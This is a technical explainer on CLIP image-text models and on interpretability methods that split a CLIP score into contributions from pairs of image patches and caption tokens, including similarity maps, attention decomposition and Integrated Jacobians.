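# Explaining CLIP scores by linking image regions to caption words

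## What a CLIP score is and what an image-text map should explain

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it receive similar lists of numbers. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021, and other organisations have since trained many more the same way. People use them to search photographs with a typed phrase, to sort images by comparing each with a set of category names, and to build larger systems such as image generators.

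For any image and caption, the model returns one number, the CLIP score, which is higher when the two fit better. A photograph of a dog leaping for a frisbee might score 0.31 with the caption "a dog is playing with frisbee". The score doesn't show whether it was raised by the dog, the frisbee, the lawn, or the word DOG on a sign in the background. Several research groups have built methods that divide the score among pairs of image pieces and caption pieces. A user can then look up how much the image region showing the frisbee and the word "frisbee" contributed together. What this division should contain depends on how the model computes the score.

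### From pixels and words to one number

Most work on explaining CLIP concerns the versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of H by W pixels cut into patches P pixels wide yields HW/P² patches (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022). At CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches give 14 × 14 = 196 patches and 32-pixel patches give 49. The encoder uses patches because attention, the central operation in a transformer, compares every element with every other, which would take too much computation for single pixels.

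The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In every layer, the network updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. By the last layer, the class token combines information from all the patches, and its output serves as the representation of the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, adopted this design from transformers for text.

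CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the original CLIP paper, describes how a caption first goes through a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The tokenizer turns a common word into one token and splits a rare word into several. Attention in the encoder lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The end-of-text token is therefore the first that can draw on the entire caption, and CLIP uses its final vector to represent the text.

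Each of the two summary vectors then passes through a linear projection into a space that both encoders share, and the model scales the results to length one. With *u* for the image embedding and *v* for the caption embedding, the CLIP score is their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is just the dot product:

score = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's values occupy a narrow band. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed a measure of caption quality based on this cosine, reports no negative values in four collections of captions. Typical values ranged from about zero to about 0.4, according to a footnote that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) reproduces. The measure multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, which is why some papers report scores around 0.75 where others report 0.3. Explanation methods use the unscaled cosine.

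An architecture of this kind is called a dual encoder. Two networks encode the two inputs separately, and the results are combined only in the final product. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* that this separation lets a search engine compute the embeddings of its whole collection in advance and store them.

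This separation makes the score harder to explain, though. A dual encoder has no attention weights between words and patches. A network that processed both together would have them, though it is unclear how good they would be as evidence. The score does not use the patches' final vectors either, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Grad-ECLIP*, because it uses only the class token's output. A patch affects the score only through what it passed to the class token in the layers before that output.

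### What the training rewards

OpenAI trained the first CLIP models on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write so many different things beside a picture. They switched to the easier task of predicting "only which text as a whole is paired with which image".

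The procedure takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the score of every image with every caption. Of the N² combinations, N are real and the rest are mismatches. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, this comes to more than a billion combinations per batch. Writing s(i, j) for the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

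The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its other parameters, sets how much a small difference in score affects the loss. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with all the images in the batch, and training lowers the average of the two terms.

This formula has no term for a region or a word. The loss depends only on the scores and on which image came with which caption. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment* that the training pairs carry no annotations linking regions to text. Suppose the word "frisbee" helps the model pick out the right caption for a photograph. The model could be responding to the disc, or to a lawn with a leaping dog on it, if lawns and leaping dogs usually come with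 that word. If both separate the true caption from the others equally well, the loss is the same.

That leaves open how much a model still learns about which words match which regions. Telling thousands of captions apart at once favours a model that can recognise objects, since many captions differ mainly in the objects they mention. Some later encoders add other kinds of training; *SigLIP 2* (2025) credits pretraining with a text decoder for its better results at finding the object that a phrase describes. If a model's training was purely contrastive, finding out whether it links the word "frisbee" to the frisbee in the image requires examining its internals.

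### Why two heatmaps cannot recover the pairing

The usual explanation of a CLIP score is a first-order attribution, which gives each image patch or caption token its own importance value. For example, Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses gradients of the score to produce both a heatmap over the image for a given caption and weights over the caption for a given image. For the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", it gives "dog" and "frisbee" the largest weights and highlights the corresponding parts of the image.

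Even together, the two displays do not show whether the model matched the dog with "dog" and the frisbee with "frisbee", though a reader may assume it did.

A small example with invented numbers makes this plain. Reduce the image to two regions and the caption to two words, and suppose that someone knows exactly how much each pair contributes to the score. In one model the contributions are these:

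| Model A | "dog" | "frisbee" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Frisbee region | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Column sum | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

In another model they are these:

| Model B | "dog" | "frisbee" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Frisbee region | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Column sum | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The row sums form the image heatmap, and the column sums form the caption heatmap. Both heatmaps are identical for the two models, as is the total of 0.14, so even carefully drawn heatmaps cannot show how the models differ. Model A pairs each word with its object, while in model B the dog's region supports "frisbee" and the frisbee's region supports "dog". A model that had learned only that dogs and frisbees appear in the same captions might look like B.

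The heatmaps leave more undetermined as the number of patches and tokens grows. For m patches and n tokens, there are m × n pairs, but the two heatmaps supply only m + n numbers, one of which is redundant because both sets have the same total. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) count 5,880 pairs for a common case of 196 patches and 30 tokens. The heatmaps determine 225 independent quantities, which leaves 5,655 undetermined.

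Some first-order methods come close to literally adding up rows and columns. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that two standard methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, give each feature its separate effect plus a share of its interactions with all the other features. The pair values therefore determine the single values, but not the reverse. Grad-ECLIP uses a different formula, but it also produces only one number per patch, so it cannot show which patches go with which words.

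Computing a separate image heatmap for each word, with that word alone as the caption, would not necessarily show what the word contributes to the full caption's score. Zhao, Lin and colleagues do something similar for a different purpose. They extract phrases such as "black car" from a caption, put each into the sentence "This is a photo of the …", and compute a heatmap for it. The heatmap may well highlight the car, but it explains the score of the image with the new sentence. In the original caption, the text encoder processes the phrase together with its neighbours and represents them all in one final vector, so the phrase can contribute differently to the original caption's score.

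### The interaction map

The pairing has to come from the original score, and the dot product offers a way in. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the simplest case, in which both inputs pass through a linear map. Adapted to an image and a caption, it runs as follows. Let the image features be xᵢ and the text features yⱼ, and let the embeddings be weighted sums of fixed vectors, u = Σᵢ xᵢUᵢ and v = Σⱼ yⱼVⱼ. Multiplying out gives

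u · v = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ (Uᵢ · Vⱼ)

If both encoders were linear, the score would be a sum of terms, each belonging to one image feature and one text feature. CLIP's encoders are far from linear, and scaling the vectors to length one is also nonlinear, so the score does not automatically split into pairs. Each method has to define a pair's contribution. Moeller and colleagues define it through gradients in both encoders, in a method called Integrated Jacobians. FIxLIP, the method in the 2025 paper by Baniecki and colleagues, fits pair values to the scores of many partly masked images and captions.

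In either case the result includes an interaction map, an array with one row per patch, one column per token, and a signed value in each cell. By the method's definition, a positive value means that the patch and token together raise the score, and a negative value means that they lower it. Some methods assign the entire score to these cells, at least approximately. Others keep separate terms for single patches and tokens, or for pairs within the image or within the caption, so the cells add up to only part of the score.

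Placing the 196 values in the column for "frisbee" back on the 14 × 14 grid gives a heatmap of where the image matches that word, computed with the full caption in place. The row for a patch gives a set of weights over the caption, showing which words the patch matches. Because the values are additive, they can also be summed over phrases and larger image regions. Moeller and colleagues add up the columns of a phrase to project it onto the image, and the rows inside a rectangle to project an object onto the caption.

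Adding columns together is often necessary because tokens are not always whole words. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the tokenizer breaks "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A heatmap for "dle" is useless to a radiologist. Rymarski and colleagues prefer to group such fragments before estimating any values, because hiding "dle" while leaving "sad" visible gives the model a nonsense caption to score.

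### Faithfulness, grounding and the kind of evidence

Suppose an interaction map shows a large positive value for "frisbee" on the patches where the frisbee is. Whether this means the model recognised a frisbee depends on three questions. First, is the map faithful to the model? Second, does it show grounding, meaning that the word is matched to the region showing what it refers to? Third, what kind of evidence in that region produced the match? The answer to any one of these can count against recognition even when the other two support it.

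A map is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model computed the score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn against using one to test the other. They also advise against testing faithfulness with correct answers supplied by humans, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. For example, an explainer for CLIP could run a separate object detector and highlight the detected frisbee whenever the caption contained "frisbee". Its maps would look plausible but would not be faithful, since they would be the same for a CLIP model with random weights. Conversely, a map that put "dog" on the frisbee would look wrong but be faithful to model B above. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a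 matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

Grounding is a property of how the model matches image and text, so a map shows it only as far as the map is faithful to the model. When a word's heatmap misses its object, the fault may lie with the model or with the explanation method, and comparing the heatmap with a hand-drawn box cannot settle which. A large value on an object also does not imply that the word names it. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) applied Integrated Jacobians to pictures from a classic study of eye movements. One picture shows a boy among several objects, including a cake, with the caption "the boy will eat the cake". When they added up only the columns for "the boy will eat", the heatmap fell on the cake, although none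 of those words refers to a cake. The vector at "eat" cannot draw on later words, but the method computes the values through the final caption vector, which does include "cake". The heatmap may describe the score well, but it is not evidence that the model treats the cake as what "eat" names.

The kind of evidence matters even when a word's heatmap falls in the right place. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples for FIxLIP, the strongest interaction joins the token "doll" to a patch in which the word "dollar" is printed, and they remark that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. The problem is visible from the location there, but it would not be for an apple with a sticker reading "apple". The heatmap for the word would fall on the fruit, inside any rectangle drawn around it, whether the match came from the fruit or from the lettering. Telling these apart requires changing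 the image, by covering the sticker or swapping the fruit for something else, and computing a new score.

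## Multiplying patch and token embeddings directly

The simplest way to build an interaction map is to keep the final patch and token vectors that CLIP otherwise discards, project them into the shared space, and take the dot product of every patch with every token. This requires one pass through each encoder and no gradients. The dot products take almost no time.

### The Image-Text Similarity Map

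Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, introduced such a map under the name Image-Text Similarity Map (ITSM). The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the image encoder and keep the final patch vectors pᵢ. Run the text encoder and keep the text vectors tⱼ.
2. Multiply each patch vector by the projection matrix P that CLIP normally applies to the class token, and each text vector by the text projection Q.
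3. Scale all the results to length one and take the dot product of every patch with every text vector: M(i, j) = (P pᵢ · Q tⱼ) / (|P pᵢ| |Q tⱼ|).
4. Arrange the values for one text vector on the patch grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and rescale it so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1.

Step 3 is the CLIP score formula with a patch in place of the class token. Li and colleagues used the text vectors that CLIP uses for scoring, so each of their maps is for a whole text, such as a category name. Moeller and colleagues, who used ITSM as a baseline for Integrated Jacobians, instead projected each token's vector, which gives one column per token. Step 4 is only for display. It discards negative values and the original scale, so a map whose similarities range from 0.20 to 0.22 gets the same contrast as one whose similarities range from 0.05 to 0.35.

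Moeller and colleagues tested two forms of this multiplication. The output form uses the final vectors, as above, and the hidden form applies the same projections to vectors from each encoder's second-to-last hidden representation. The hidden form linked words to their objects more often, but both forms did much worse than Integrated Jacobians.

In the first maps, Li and colleagues found that the patches most similar to a text lay mostly in the background, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suspected the pooling step, which condenses the patches into one vector, because an image encoder with much cleaner attention maps still gave inverted results. They then froze CLIP and trained new projections with different kinds of pooling. Average pooling again favoured the background, while max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each channel, produced maps that highlighted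 the objects. They also proposed subtracting the map from 1, which needs no training.

### ABE-CLIP's token-patch score

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABE-CLIP*, use the same products to compute a new matching score. They want a model to tell which adjective belongs to which object, which CLIP does badly. For each token j, their method finds the K patches with the highest similarity and averages those K values. It then averages the results over all n tokens:

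φⱼ = (1/K) Σ M(i, j), summed over the K best patches for token j

S = (1/n) Σⱼ φⱼ

The default is K = 5. A small K leaves out most of the background, and accuracy changed little between K = 3 and K = 10 in the paper's experiments.

The formula does not depend on where the chosen patches are, and the patches chosen for "red" and "cube" can be different. If each token's vector held only the meaning of its own word, "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" would get the same S as "a red cylinder and a yellow cube", because the two captions contain the same words. Any difference has to come from the text encoder, which mixes information from earlier words into each token's vector.

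That mixing can also produce misleading matches. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the image shows a yellow cylinder and a red cube, but the token "red" matches patches on the cylinder. Word order may be part of the reason, because at "red" the encoder has already processed "a yellow cylinder and" but has not reached "cube".

Zhang and colleagues therefore edit the token vectors before multiplying. They estimate how an adjective such as "red" shifts the vectors of similar objects, add that shift to the vector for "cube", and subtract the corresponding shift for "yellow". They also add the original vector for "cube" to the vector for "red". This helps with matching, but it makes the new map for "red" partly a map for "cube", so the map no longer explains what CLIP did with the original token. The final score weights the edited token-patch part at 0.7 and the ordinary CLIP score at 0.3.

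They tested the method on pairs of captions that differ only in which object has which attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. They also applied it to FG-CLIP, a variant whose developers added a training loss that matches image regions with phrases. These are the percentages correct for the models with 16-pixel patches:

| Model and score | ARO-A | SugarCrepe (swapped attributes) | ABC-6K |
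|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary score | 61.9 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| CLIP, ABE-CLIP score | 67.1 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| FG-CLIP, ordinary score | 64.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| FG-CLIP, ABE-CLIP score | 84.5 | 82.0 | 85.5 |

Multiplying the embeddings directly helps FG-CLIP a great deal but CLIP only a little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP lacks the match between individual tokens and individual patches that the method relies on. Their maps for "floor" and "strawberry" are consistent with this explanation, since the CLIP maps miss both and the FG-CLIP maps highlight some of the right patches.

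### Why the products do not divide the CLIP score

In the linear case described earlier, each embedding was a weighted sum of input features, so the products of features added up to the score. CLIP's image embedding isn't computed from the final patch vectors, so replacing them all with random numbers would turn the output-form map into noise without changing the CLIP score. The same is true of the final token vectors, except the end-of-text token's.

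The hidden form avoids this objection because its patch vectors do feed the class token. But they do so through the last layer's attention weights and matrices, which a direct product leaves out.

CLIP's training loss does not encourage the final patch vectors to resemble any text. Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tune CLIP to match regions with phrases, give this as the reason CLIP's patch features match text weakly.

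Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured the result in 26 contrastive models. They compared each patch with the sentence "a photo of a …", completed with the name of the object, and checked whether patches on the object scored higher on average than the background. For OpenAI's CLIP, they did in 2.0% of images with the ViT-B/16 model and 4.3% with the larger ViT-L/14. None of the 26 models exceeded 22.5%. These figures come from the layer before the last, so the hidden form has the problem too. Most ordinary image classifiers built on vision transformers gave the opposite result, and in many of them the object patches scored higher in over 95% of images.

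A model can work correctly and still produce an inverted map. Schaffer and colleagues prove this for a toy classifier with one attention layer. Its weights contain a number α that scales what attention passes on, and the other weights compensate so that the output stays the same. The object's patches score higher than the background on average for any positive α, and lower for any α of −1 or below. The difference approaches zero as α grows large in either direction. All these versions give the same optimal answers, so a loss based on the answers cannot distinguish between them. The toy model is far simpler than CLIP and does not explain why CLIP's maps come out inverted, but it shows that a correct output does not guarantee a meaningful patch map.

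Inverting the map often helps in practice. *AnchorPrune* (2026), a method for discarding unneeded patches in larger vision-language models, got better results on two benchmarks with negated similarities, though it does not claim that CLIP's similarities are inverted everywhere. Schaffer and colleagues also trained 232 small contrastive models on artificial data and found both inverted and non-inverted maps. The direction depended mostly on how strongly the object stood out from the background noise, and could change with the random seed. A user would therefore have to check each model before inverting its maps, and the values in an inverted map still would not add up to the score.

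Patch vectors can also contain information that the score leaves out. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes an image in which the class token attends mainly to a table, while other patches also attend to a bottle and a socket away from the centre. A patch map might correctly highlight the bottle even though little information about it reached the image embedding.

### The start-of-text token

The text side is also distorted. CLIP's tokenizer puts a start-of-text token before every caption. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) measured the end-of-text token's attention in the last layer, using requests such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". On average, 0.68 went to the start-of-text token. The words that described the object received 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 for words such as "please" and "segment".

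The start-of-text token has the same vector for every caption because no token comes before it, so most of the attention in that layer goes to a token that carries no information about the caption. Lee and Choi also ranked each image's 576 patches by similarity to the end-of-text embedding, and the patches on the described object clustered near the bottom. They attribute this reversal to contrastive training, which aligns only the two summary vectors, and argue that the start-of-text token makes it worse by leaving less room for the caption's meaning.

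The measurement is clear, but it does not show how much the start-of-text token distorts the maps. A token's contribution depends on the vector it passes on as well as its attention weight, so a token with 0.68 of the attention may not contribute 0.68 of the result. Maps can also be inverted without a start-of-text token. Schaffer and colleagues' small contrastive models had no such token, because each "caption" was a single vector, and many of them still gave inverted maps. Lee and Choi's ranking compares patches with the whole text, so it does not test the columns of a map for individual words.

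### Splitting the image embedding by patch

A more principled approach looks at what each patch sends to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to the class token's vector instead of replacing it. The final vector is therefore a sum of everything that the layers added. Attention is itself a sum over positions in the image and over heads, the parallel units into which each attention layer divides its work. Before scaling to length one, the image embedding is

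u = P z⁰ + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ c(i, l, h) + Σₗ P mₗ

with c(i, l, h) = a(i, l, h) · P W(l, h) zᵢ

z⁰ is the class token's starting vector, and mₗ is what the feed-forward block of layer l adds to the class token's vector. c(i, l, h) is the contribution of position i to the class token through head h of layer l. It is the vector zᵢ at that position as it enters the layer, transformed by the head's matrix W and the projection P and multiplied by the attention weight a. Position 0 is the class token.

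Taking the dot product with the caption embedding v and dividing by the length of u splits the CLIP score into the same terms. Summing a patch's terms over all layers and heads gives its value in a heatmap. Unlike the entries of ITSM, these values are parts of the actual score.

The equation leaves out the normalisation steps inside the network. Gandelsman and colleagues handle the last one by recording its mean and standard deviation for each image and treating them as constants. The sum is then exact for that image, but altering one patch would change the constants, and therefore every other patch's value.

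The heatmap also leaves out the starting vector, the feed-forward blocks and the class token's attention to itself. Gandelsman and colleagues justify this by replacing terms with their averages over many images and measuring how well the model still classifies. Averaging all the feed-forward terms lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 75.3% to 74.1% for ViT-L/14 and from 70.2% to 67.0% for ViT-B/16. Averaging the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. The way these terms vary between images therefore matters little for choosing a category, but the terms themselves could still be large and make up a good part of a particular image's score.

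The sum also omits indirect effects, which is a more serious problem. By the late layers, a patch's vector contains information from other patches, and the sum attributes all of it to the last position to pass it on. A large value on the frisbee's patch may partly reflect information from the dog.

The heatmaps still fall on objects much more reliably than direct products do. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, Gandelsman and colleagues classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. They also used the split by head to find heads that respond to location, and averaged out those heads' contributions in a test where the background misleads the model about the type of bird. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five trials with random heads reached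 57.7%.

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared this way of reading the patches with using the final patch vectors. They summed the contributions c over heads, one layer at a time, and compared each patch's result with the name of an object in the image. For ViT-B/16, the best-matching patch lay inside the object's box in 19.9% of cases with the final patch vectors and in 65.7% with the contributions from the last layer.

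They also traced the poor match to one step in the last layer. The best-matching patch fell inside the box in 48.9% of cases when they used the attention output at each patch, but in only 19.2% after the network added that output to the patch's existing vector. The frozen model thus contains the information that ITSM is meant to show, but the final patch vectors are a poor source for it.

Both methods use a single embedding v for the whole caption, so each patch receives one number rather than one per word. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", a high value on the cube could come from "red", from "cube", or from both together. Using "red" alone as the text would explain a different score, for the reason given earlier. The text encoder is also a transformer that adds up contributions, so one could split v by token in the same way and multiply the two sums. However, the terms omitted on each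 side would then multiply with everything on the other, and each token's contribution would still include information from the words before it.

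## Splitting the score with gradients through both encoders

Integrated Jacobians divides both embeddings at once, the image's by patch and the caption's by token. It follows gradients through every operation between the chosen layer and the output, including the feed-forward blocks that the sum over attention heads leaves out. However, it explains a difference between scores instead of the score itself, because it compares the real image and caption with two reference inputs meant to carry no information.

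*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) first derived the method for text models that run the same encoder on two sentences and compare the results. Moeller (the same Möller, spelled differently) and colleagues extended it to CLIP, whose two encoders differ. Both papers build on integrated gradients, a method for models with a single input.

### Averaging gradients along a path

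A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as one input feature changes. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives a quick estimate of the feature's contribution, but the estimate can be far off when the function is curved. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, although the function rises by only 1 between x = 0 and x = 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017. They choose a reference input r, go in a straight line from r to the actual input a, and average the gradient along the way. A point on the line is x(α) = r + α(a − r), with α running from 0 to 1, and the contribution of feature i is

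(a − r)ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

These contributions add up to exactly f(a) − f(r), because integrating a function's derivative along a path gives the function's total change. In the example, the gradient averages 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, which is the correct answer.

If the caption were held fixed, this would be a first-order attribution of the image. To get a number for each pair of image region and caption word, we have to vary both the image and the caption.

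### The derivation for two inputs

Let g be the image encoder and h the text encoder, each including the final projection and the scaling to length one. The CLIP score of image a and caption b is then

f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) hₖ(b)

where k runs over the dimensions of the shared space. The index i picks out one of the numbers that represent the image, and j one of those that represent the caption. With a reference image r_a and a reference caption r_b, the derivation starts from this combination of four scores:

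D = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

D is easier to read when grouped as [f(a, b) − f(r_a, b)] − [f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b)]. The first bracket is the gain in score from replacing the reference image with the real one when the real caption is present. The second is the same gain with the reference caption. Any bonus that an image gets regardless of the caption appears in both brackets and cancels, so D keeps only what depends on the image and the caption together.

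Each difference can be written as the integral of a derivative. Doing this once for the caption and once for the image gives a double integral:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

Here x moves from r_a to a, and y from r_b to b. The mixed second derivative measures how much the effect of image feature i changes when caption feature j changes. Everything so far holds for any differentiable model with two inputs.

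The next step needs a dual encoder. Since g does not depend on the caption and h does not depend on the image, the mixed derivative is a sum of products:

∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ ∂gₖ(x)/∂xᵢ · ∂hₖ(y)/∂yⱼ

Each product has one factor that depends only on x and one that depends only on y, so the double integral separates into an integral over the image path times an integral over the caption path. The integral would not separate this way if a single network processed the image and text together.

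Both paths are straight lines, as in integrated gradients, so the factors (a − r_a)ᵢ and (b − r_b)ⱼ come out of the integrals. What remains on the image side is

Jᵃ(k, i) = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

and Jᵇ(k, j) is the corresponding integral for the caption. The table of derivatives of all a function's outputs with respect to all its inputs is its Jacobian, hence the name Integrated Jacobians. Putting the pieces together gives the contribution of one image feature and one caption feature:

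A(i, j) = (a − r_a)ᵢ [ Σₖ Jᵃ(k, i) Jᵇ(k, j) ] (b − r_b)ⱼ

The sum of A(i, j) over all i and j is exactly D.

### From features to patches and tokens

Each patch and token has many of these features. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, 768 numbers represent each patch and 512 represent each token, so A has about 2.3 billion values for 196 patches and 30 tokens. Because the values are additive, Moeller and colleagues sum all those that belong to the same patch and token, which gives the 5,880 cells of the interaction map.

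The sums can also be done in a different order, which avoids computing the billions of values. For each patch p, add up (a − r_a)ᵢ Jᵃ(k, i) over the features i of that patch. This gives a vector G_p in the shared space. Do the same for each token t to get a vector H_t. The cell for the pair is then

value(p, t) = G_p · H_t

This resembles the Image-Text Similarity Map, which also takes the dot product of a patch vector with a text vector. The difference is that the vectors G add up to g(a) − g(r_a), the change in the image embedding between the reference and the real image, and the vectors H add up to h(b) − h(r_b). The total of the map is therefore

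D = (g(a) − g(r_a)) · (h(b) − h(r_b))

The vectors G do not depend on the caption, so a user comparing several captions for one photograph needs to compute them only once.

The same derivation works for two images or two captions, with the same encoder applied to both. Moeller and colleagues use it to show, for example, which parts of two differently worded captions match.

### What the map adds up to

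Suppose the photograph of the dog and its caption have a CLIP score of 0.31, and the model gives these scores when a reference replaces one or both of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Real caption | Padding caption |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Black image | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The map then adds up to

0.31 − 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.12

Replacing the black image with the photograph raises the score by 0.13 with the real caption and by 0.01 with the padding caption. The map divides the 0.12 difference among the pairs and does not include the other 0.19 of the score.

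Cells can make up a different share of the map than of the CLIP score. If the cells joining "frisbee" to the frisbee's patches add up to 0.06, they make up half of the map but only about a fifth of the score. The map accounts for the full score only if the three reference terms are near zero or cancel out.

### The reference terms in CLIP

Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens as references. They assume that all three reference terms are about zero, so the map sums to approximately the CLIP score. The first version of this work, *Explaining Vision-Language Similarities in Dual Encoders with Feature-Pair Attributions* (Möller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), makes the same assumption. Neither that version nor the later preprint reports measured values of these terms for CLIP.

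The assumption that an uninformative pair scores zero may not hold. CLIP's training loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score in a batch would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not push uninformative pairs toward zero. CLIP scores also fall in a narrow range with few or no negative values, so an uninformative pair may well score above zero, and even a modest reference term would be large relative to that range.

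For two images, the assumption always fails if both have the same black reference. An embedding of length one has a cosine of 1 with itself, so f(r_a, r_b) is 1. The same happens if two captions share a padding sequence as their reference.

The best measurements come from sentence encoders. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) compared the sentences of a standard similarity benchmark with references made of padding of the same length. They found that 85.8% of the similarities were within 0.1 of zero. The similarity between the two references was close to 1, as expected, and they call this term "never negligible". For these models, the map therefore adds up to roughly the score plus 1.

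It is unclear how far this carries over to CLIP. A black image and a padding caption go through different encoders, so their similarity need not be near 1. However, the tolerance of 0.1 looks small for sentence encoders because their similarities can approach 1, but it would be about a third of a CLIP score of 0.31.

Möller and colleagues also tested how much the reference terms distort the individual values. They trained two copies of a sentence encoder identically, but shifted the embeddings in one so that the reference terms vanished, and then compared the two copies' maps. For sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.75, the rank correlation between the maps was 0.81 at layer eleven of twelve. For pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine. The largest values agreed better, with the top ten in each map overlapping by 0.83 at layer eleven, on a scale from 0 to 1.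 For very dissimilar sentences, the maps did not agree.

Later papers describe these results more favourably. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), reports that the approximate values correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. Shankar and colleagues, who applied the method to CLIP, cite the 2024 paper as evidence of very good agreement and conclude that the reference terms can be ignored in practice. The original results support this for similar sentences and a layer near the output, but they don't include a test on CLIP.

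A user can quickly compute the three reference scores for a particular image and caption to check whether they are large. If they are, the map still divides D exactly, apart from numerical error, and D may even be more useful than the score itself. For example, if every uninformative pair scored about 0.15, D would be the score minus 0.15, which measures how much better the pair fits than an uninformative one.

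The choice of reference matters more when the reference carries information. For example, a black image may fit the caption "a dark room at night" well. Subtracting f(r_a, b) would then remove part of the match between the photograph and the caption, and dark patches in the photograph would get little credit because they barely differ from the reference.

### Making the sum exact

The 2023 version of the method avoided the problem by changing the model. Möller and colleagues subtracted the reference's embedding from every embedding, so the reference's own embedding became zero and all the reference terms vanished. A zero vector cannot be scaled to length one, so they also replaced the cosine with an ordinary dot product. The map then added up exactly to the model's score.

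The changed model had to be fine-tuned, and it lost some accuracy. The best sentence encoder's rank correlation with human similarity ratings (where 100 is perfect) was 85.9 with the change and 87.6 when fine-tuned without it, using cosine as the measure in both cases. In 2024 Möller and colleagues found that they could keep the cosine, because the numerical calculation evaluates only points close to the reference, never the reference itself. This reduced the loss to 0.3 points (87.5 against 87.8).

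The exact map would explain the adjusted model, not the existing CLIP model that someone wants to study. Moeller and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and accepted the approximation.

### Computing the map

A computer cannot evaluate the integrals exactly, so it averages the Jacobian over N points along each line, at α = 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. Moeller and colleagues use N = 50. Because the integrals separate, this takes 50 points for the image and 50 for the caption instead of 2,500 pairs. Each point requires a gradient for every dimension of the embedding. ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions, so each encoder needs 25,600 gradients, though a graphics processor can compute many in parallel.

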